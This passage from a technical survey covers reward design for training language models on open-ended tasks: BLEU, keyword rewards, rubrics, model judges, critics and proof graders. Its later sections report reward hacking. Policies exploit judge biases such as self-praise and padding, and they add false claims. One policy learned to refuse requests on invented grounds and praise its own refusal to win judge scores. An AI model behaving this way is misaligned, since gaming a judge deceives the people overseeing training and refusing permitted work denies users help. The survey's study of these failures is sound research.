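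The researchers then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They selected the 5,000 prompts on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores from a pool of mostly writing tasks. They compared the result with other training on the same prompts. The table shows average scores on four instruction-following tests, graded by a GPT model. Llama-3.1-8B had already received one round of supervised fine-tuning on the whole pool.

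| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Random reward | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 35.3 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 25.8 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | not tested | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Shao and colleagues saw gains on mathematics even with random rewards. Random rewards gave almost no gains here, so the gains from BLEU are of a different kind. Training with BLEU came close to training with the reward model on all three models and beat supervised fine-tuning on the two Qwen models. BLEU also takes far less computing, and scoring can be up to 48 times faster than with the 8B reward model. On factual questions with long answers, the 7B model trained with BLEU was more accurate than the reward-model and supervised fine-tuning versions on two test sets, and level with the reward-model version on the third.

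A small human test is less conclusive than Chang and colleagues suggest. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of responses, each with one from a model trained with BLEU and one from a model trained with a reward model, without knowing which was which. One annotator judged the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the other model's response in 47.5% of pairs and may have preferred it more often than the BLEU-trained model's.

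### Checks drawn from the reference

BLEU gives "and a" the same weight as the key term of an explanation. Jiang and colleagues tried to keep only the important parts of the reference in a method called RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards). Before training, a language model lists the key points a response must address and picks short keywords for each from the reference. These keywords make up about 15% of the reference's text. The model also writes small programs that test the style of a response, such as its length or formatting, and gives each program a weight. During training, ordinary code does all the scoring.

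The content score compares the order of the keywords as well as their presence:

$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(K^m_{\text{ref}},\,K^m_{\text{resp}})}{\max(|K^m_{\text{ref}}|,\,|K^m_{\text{resp}}|)}$$

M is the number of key points, and each K is the sequence of a key point's keywords as they occur in the reference or the response, including repeats. LCS is the length of the longest keyword sequence that appears in the same order in both. The style score is the total weight of the checks the response passes, and the final reward is the average of the two scores.

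For the request to explain opportunity cost, the reference might define it with the keywords "choice" and "best alternative", then give an example with "concert", "evening shift" and "wages". A response that uses both definition keywords in order scores 1 on the first point. If its example mentions the concert and the wages but not the shift, it scores 2/3 on the second, for a content score of 0.83. If it passes a length check worth 0.6 and fails a formatting check worth 0.4, its style score is 0.6 and its reward is 0.72.

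An equally good explanation that uses a different example, such as a field planted with wheat instead of corn, would score 0 on the second point. Jiang and colleagues use three references and take the best match for each point, which helps only if one of them contains a similar example. Matching keywords also doesn't check whether the sentences around them are true.

The denominator discourages padding because each repeated keyword lengthens the response's sequence and lowers the score. With a reward based only on the share of keywords present, the policy wrote extremely long responses to fit them all in, and its average on five tests fell from 31.1 to 17.8. The choice of keywords also matters, since using random words from the reference as keywords gave an average of 27.0.

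Jiang and colleagues compared several rewards on 10,000 requests with reference answers written by GPT-4o-mini. The averages below combine four percentages with one score out of ten.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 |
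| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLVRR scored highest, beating even supervised fine-tuning on ten times as many examples, though by only 0.6 and 1.3 points. On the 7B model, about four-fifths of its lead over the reward model comes from two tests of whether a response obeys explicit constraints, which resemble RLVRR's own style checks. The lead was 0.8 and 1.4 points on the two tests of general conversation that compare responses with another model's.

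Using BLEU as the reward did worse than supervised fine-tuning in Jiang and colleagues' experiments but better in Chang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen. Chang and colleagues mostly used writing tasks selected for low BLEU scores, while Jiang and colleagues sampled their prompts at random. The two teams also took their reference answers from different sources, and each was promoting its own method, so BLEU's true rank is probably between the two results.

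RLVRR's reward is easy to combine with a rule-based reward for mathematics because ordinary code computes both. After training on 5,000 mathematics problems with the rule and 5,000 open-ended requests with RLVRR, the 3B model averaged 51.9 on mathematics and 30.7 on the open-ended tests. When a reward model replaced RLVRR for the open-ended half, the averages were 50.4 and 28.2. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems alone also gave 51.9 on mathematics, but only 22.6 on the open-ended tests.

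### The limits of one good answer

Most of the evidence for equivalence verifiers and probability rewards comes from short answers, typically about ten words long according to Jiang and colleagues. Su and colleagues' mathematics answers were longer, averaging 34 to 54 words depending on the school level, but many of those words showed the steps around a result that the verifier could check. Two essays on the same subject share no such result, so a verifier that checked them for equivalence would have to reject nearly every good essay or define "equivalent" so loosely that it was judging quality.

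Probability rewards can be computed for longer texts, but in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, RLPR on full-length responses scored less than a point above supervised fine-tuning on the same 10,000 examples and slightly below the reward model. Overlap rewards have the best results on long responses, but language models assigned nearly all of the scores.

All these rewards treat the reference as the best possible response. A copy of it gets a BLEU score of 1, the maximum, so a response that improves on it must score lower. An equivalence verifier that follows its instructions rejects an answer that corrects a mistake in the reference. This does little harm when the reference is a carefully checked answer to a factual question. But when the task is to write a short story, a policy gets a higher reward for approaching the reference's ending than for finding a better one.

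## Scoring free text with rubrics and model judges

A developer who doesn't want to tie the reward to one stored answer can list what any good answer should do. Such a list is a *rubric*, and each item on it is a criterion, often with a weight. A model judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

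where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise.

For the request to explain opportunity cost, the rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Defines opportunity cost as the value of the best alternative given up | 5 |
| States that a choice can have an opportunity cost even if it costs no money | 3 |
| Gives a concrete example | 2 |

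A response that meets only the first and third criteria scores 7 out of 10, for a reward of 0.7, whether its example is a missed evening shift or a field planted with wheat. If the judge wrongly credits the second criterion, perhaps because the response mentions money, the reward rises to 1.0.

GRPO can magnify such a mistake because it rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt deserve 0.7 and the judge overrates one of them. That response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same values as if it were the only correct answer in the group.

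### What the yes/no form recovers

Each criterion turns part of an open-ended task into a yes/no question. The judge's verdict is a single word, so a program can extract it reliably and add up the points. Very different responses can earn full marks, and a developer can see which criteria a response failed. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary RLVR is a special case in which the rubric's only criterion is that the answer is correct.

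Even with yes/no questions, the score depends on the judge's opinion, because there is no answer key for whether a newly written explanation makes the point about money. Someone also has to choose the criteria and their weights.

A program can still check some criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has the judge score some criteria itself, at 0, 0.5 or 1. For others, the judge only copies the relevant value from the response and passes it to a scoring tool. This suits a criterion such as "gives the journey time as 90 minutes", where the judge can find the stated time and the tool can compare it with 90 minutes.

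*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a weighted sum also lets easy criteria make up for a missed essential one. In the example, a response with a wrong definition can still earn 0.5. One alternative is to group criteria that must all hold. If the definition and example criteria earn their combined 7 points only when both are met, the same response earns 0.3.

### Rubrics written by language models

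Gunjal and colleagues used about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. Two OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each prompt from its reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average, and labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

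The rubrics vary in quality. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric gives credit for calculating the full deficit, recommending a much smaller initial dose, and explaining why the smaller dose is safer, while an answer key could contain only the dose.

The one-sentence reference answer to a chemistry question about boric acid is that the acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Only 5 of the rubric's 24 positive points are for this fact. The question also asks about "immulcifiers", presumably meaning emulsifiers, and the rubric gives 4 points for explaining what "immulcifiers" do.

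The main baseline was a judge that scored each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Rubrics improved on it by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and by 7% on GPQA. A smaller experiment separates the effects of the rubric and the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

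| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge with a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Using a reference answer helped about as much as using a rubric written without one, and writing the rubric from the reference answer added about four more points. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than the judge with a reference answer, but a gap of 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts is too small to support that claim.

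The yes/no verdicts may matter less than the formula suggests, because the strongest version, which produced the rubric results in the table, has the judge read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10. The weights also mattered little. In another test, removing the labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Most of the benefit seems to come from telling the judge what to look for in each response. Using a fixed list of general criteria for every prompt did worse.

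GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain may come from the policy learning that model's scoring biases. The smaller gain on GPQA is more reliable evidence, because its multiple-choice answers can be checked against a key.

### Checklists tested against known answers

The harm from a faulty rubric is easiest to measure on a task where a program can check the answers. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Cohere's 7-billion-parameter model Command R7B on 56,339 prompts with constraints such as length limits and forbidden words. A program could check every constraint, but the researchers did not use its results in the training reward. Instead, DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, and a model judge marked each item. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel",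 a response that meets two of these earns 2/3.

After 500 training steps with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, as the judge, the model's score on IFEval, a test of such constraints, rose from 73.9% to 85.0%. It reached 88.9% when the program supplied the reward instead.

Splitting the prompt into individual constraints made the judge more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B had a Youden's index of 0.57 on individual constraints, compared with 0.26 when it judged in one step whether a response met all of them. Averaging K verdicts also reduces noise. If the judge's errors are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K).

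Partial credit favors incomplete responses. A response that breaks one of ten constraints still scores 0.9, while a strict check would give it 0. Longer checklists do not remove this bias. Dash and colleagues conclude that checklists help most when a single overall verdict would be noisy and when incomplete responses don't score too high.

They then varied the checklist and the judge separately. The table gives IFEval scores after 200 steps.

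| Checklist | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the untrained policy | 75.07% | 80.97% |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41% | 84.00% |
| The true constraints | 85.90% | 86.58% |

Training with the program reached 87.20% in the same number of steps. With the larger judge, flaws in DeepSeek-R1's checklists therefore lowered the score by 2.6 points, and the judge's mistakes lowered it by another 0.6. Choosing the right criteria mattered more than applying them perfectly, even though the prompt stated the constraints, which made them easier to list than the qualities of a good essay.

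### When the policy judges itself

Running a separate judge takes a lot of compute, so Dash and colleagues also had the policy mark its own checklists. In the simplest version, the policy's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Because the policy and judge shared parameters, an update could raise the reward by making the judge more lenient, which can't happen with a fixed judge. The model ended up approving almost every response, and when all responses pass, GRPO has no differences in reward to train on.

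To counter this, the researchers trained the model's judging on examples with known verdicts, added some of its recent responses to those examples, and took several votes on each item. They also penalized "yes" votes on responses that had failed overall. Together, these measures raised the score to 77.0% after 100 steps.

That is still well below the results with a separate judge, although those runs were longer. When the untrained policy served as a fixed judge, training gave no improvement (73.83%). The gain from self-judging therefore probably comes largely from the examples with known verdicts, which a developer would have to obtain for every new kind of task.

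### A critic that looks for the weakest point

Some tasks have more possible criteria than anyone can practically list or check. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a second model, the critic, to name the one point in a response most likely to be wrong, such as a date in a biography or an input on which a program might fail. An outside validator checks only that point. If the validator finds an error, the critic earns 1 and the policy, the model that wrote the response, earns 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. *RLAC* uses these verdicts to train both models with DPO.

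A response meets every criterion exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so a critic that always picked that criterion would make the other checks unnecessary. But the method depends on the critic's skill. If one of 20 claims is false, checking one claim at random catches it 5% of the time.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, with 120 people for training and 50 for testing.

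| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Factual accuracy | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | none |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | none |
| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic matched the accuracy of full checking with less than a fifth of the checks. The reduction was larger on programming, where training used 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million. A 7-billion-parameter coding model averaged 50.8% before training, 52.3% after training with the full set of tests, and 53.2% after training with the critic.

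The critic has to keep learning. With a frozen critic, Qwen3-4B reached about the same accuracy but wrote only 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 when the critic kept training. The model had learned to avoid the critic's usual objections by making fewer claims. In the programming test, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%.

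The validator matters even more, since replacing its verdicts with random ones lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy to slightly below the untrained model's. Wu and colleagues expect the method to extend to stories, but that would require a validator that can confirm a critic's judgment that, for example, an ending is weak, and no such validator exists.

### Graders for written proofs

A mathematical proof in ordinary language is an intermediate case. No program can check it as Lean checks a formal proof, but mathematicians usually agree on whether it is valid, so their verdicts can serve as an answer key for training a grader. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had experts score model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a grader to analyze proofs with the reward

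$$1 - |s'-s|$$

where s′ is the grader's score and s is the expert's.

A grader can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while reporting a fault that isn't there. To prevent this, DeepSeek added a second grader, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Multiplying the reward by the second grader's rating raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the first grader's scores less accurate. The second grader also supplied those quality figures, so the rise is weaker evidence of improvement than a rise in expert ratings would be.

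The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work, and its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

where R_proof is the grader's score, and R_self is high when the self-assessment agrees with that score and reports real faults. A flawed proof that the model honestly scores 0 can earn 0.24, while the same proof presented as complete earns nothing. A complete proof that the model recognizes as complete earns 1.

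As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. DeepSeek sampled many analyses of each proof, had the second grader check the reported faults, and used the lowest confirmed score as a new label. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling. Human experts marked the final results, in which the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The model used a great deal of search, starting with 64 attempts per problem and 64 analyses of each attempt.

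Other developers have adopted similar rewards. *QED-Nano* (2026) uses GRPO and a rubric-based grader to train a small model to write proofs. The grader has to agree closely with human marks and run fast enough not to delay training. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) largely reused DeepSeek's reward in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* but dropped the self-assessment part. They trained on 9,597 problems that their model had solved in one to three of four attempts. Three versions of the model then worked together at the 2026 IMO and scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff.

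The system's own graders and a separate jury of models had both estimated about 32 points. The whole difference from the official score came from two problems, on which the official graders gave one point each. The system required 16 perfect scores before it accepted a proof, but extra votes add little when judges miss the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading model judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

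### When the judge misapplies a criterion

A rubric reward can rise without a matching improvement in the responses if the judge credits criteria that a response doesn't meet, or if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same responses with the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

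Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They counted a mark as wrong if all three panel members rejected it, and weighted each criterion as the rubric did.

| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

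Part of the rise under the weak judge could come from genuine improvements becoming rarer as training levels off, which would raise the share of wrong credits even if the judge's error rate stayed constant. But a separate test suggests that training with the weak judge also eventually made the policy worse. The medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same growth in wrong credits under the weak judge.

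The 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit fall into three groups of similar size. In 36%, the response met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge inferred something that the response never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The most common specific mistake was overlooking a missing part, even though the grading prompt allowed a yes only if the response met every part of a criterion. Splitting criteria with several parts into single claims should make this mistake less likely. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same.

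A panel of leading models is too expensive for many developers, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same responses without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and stopped narrowing at about the time those scores stopped rising. The weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of the runs, or nearly, so it gave no such warning.

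### Biases that a policy can find

Some judges favor features that no criterion mentions. To study how a policy discovers such a bias, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added one in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with an ordinary rubric reward plus a bonus of 0.5 for one of four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. They tried each bonus on an instruction-following dataset and a medical one.

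The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. The timing seems to depend on whether the feature appears in good responses early in training, since the ordinary reward then reinforces it too. On the instruction-following data, the favored words were about as common in good responses as in poor ones, and the policy began to exploit them at step 116, whereas self-praise was more common in poor responses, and the policy did not begin to exploit it until step 478. Six runs are weak evidence for this pattern, and real biases may be much weaker than a bonus of 0.5.

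The self-praising policies lost a good deal of ability. The policy trained on medical data scored 36.1% on HealthBench with the self-praise bonus and 47.4% without it. The policy trained on instruction-following data scored 23.7% on a test of that skill with the bonus and 33.3% without it. But on Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares responses, this second policy scored higher with the bonus (10.5%) than without it (8.5%). A lost ability can therefore fail to show up on a test graded by a model, and the weaker policy can even get the higher score.

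Better judges can make the problem harder to see without solving it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as a standard judge, both to label training data for the smaller judges that supplied the rewards and to evaluate the finished policies.

When the small judges scored responses without reasoning, every policy eventually hacked them. The small judges' scores kept rising while the standard judge's scores fell, as happens when policies overoptimize learned reward models. Larger judges only delayed the hacking. A 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the standard judge slightly more often when it used rubrics the standard judge had written, but policies still hacked it.

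Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring earned high scores from the evaluating judge as well. The researchers read more than 100 responses from one such policy, a Llama-3.1-8B model, and found that it had learned to refuse requests on invented grounds and praise its own refusal. The policy was now hacking the evaluating judge instead of the training judge, and changing the evaluating judge's instructions did not stop it.

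The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. This policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, graded by GPT-4.1, while Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. Two policies based on Qwen models scored lower, so the result depends on the starting model. The small reasoning judges were trained on the standard judge's written reasoning and may have learned its weaknesses as well as its skill. Judges trained without that reasoning failed in the usual way, and the policies trained against them got high scores only from those same judges.

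### When the rubric omits what matters

A judge that applies a rubric perfectly can still reward a worse response. The example rubric gives 1.0 to an explanation of opportunity cost that meets all three criteria, even if it then adds five paragraphs of padding and a false claim about inflation.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this failure in the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The three-model panel preferred the trained policy's responses to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

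The rubrics' contents probably explain this. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was on criteria that rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The responses became much longer and contained more false claims.

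A stronger judge also roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and reduced it even more in science. But even in the best of the four runs, the panel, judging without rubrics, preferred the trained policy on only 37.6% of prompts.

No people compared these responses, and the panel may dislike long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setting only once. But all three judges agreed on the direction of each change, and the growing number of false claims is a problem even for readers who prefer long answers. The finding also casts doubt on HealthBench as a measure of overall quality, because 76.1% of its weight rewards what a response includes. The HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards* could therefore hide a similar loss.

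Rubrics don't have to make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small run on 402 prompts, with about seven expert-curated criteria each. The number of validation responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, while average length fell by a third. The judge cost about $12 for the whole run. These prompts gave detailed instructions, which may have left less room for padding than an open medical question does.

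Gunjal and colleagues included "pitfall" criteria, which penalize bad content, but these made no difference to their results. The researchers suggest that models struggle to predict which mistakes a policy will make. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step so the policy cannot tune its responses to one fixed list. This makes the existing criteria harder to exploit but cannot supply a missing one. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defective rubrics before training.

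### How laboratories reward tasks without answer keys

Developers now use rubrics in large-scale training, though usually alongside other rewards. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all from Chinese companies. DeepSeek-V4's training combines rubric-guided data with a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. GLM-5's criteria for conversation and role-play cover instruction following, expressiveness, creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues.

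*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a training method that separates verifiable tasks from the rest, much as DeepSeek did in 2024. For science and mathematics, the developers use model-based verifiers, which beat Math-Verify by 2.0% on average in a test over 450 training steps. For tasks without a checkable answer, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference and estimates how likely the response is to be better. It lowers that estimate when a response is too long, which kept response length from growing out of control during training.

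StepFun uses rubrics only for research reports written by an agent. A model judge reads the research question, the rubric and the report, and marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. According to the survey, other companies often document their use of rubrics only partly, so outsiders can rarely tell how much of a model's training reward came from a rubric and how much from a reward model.
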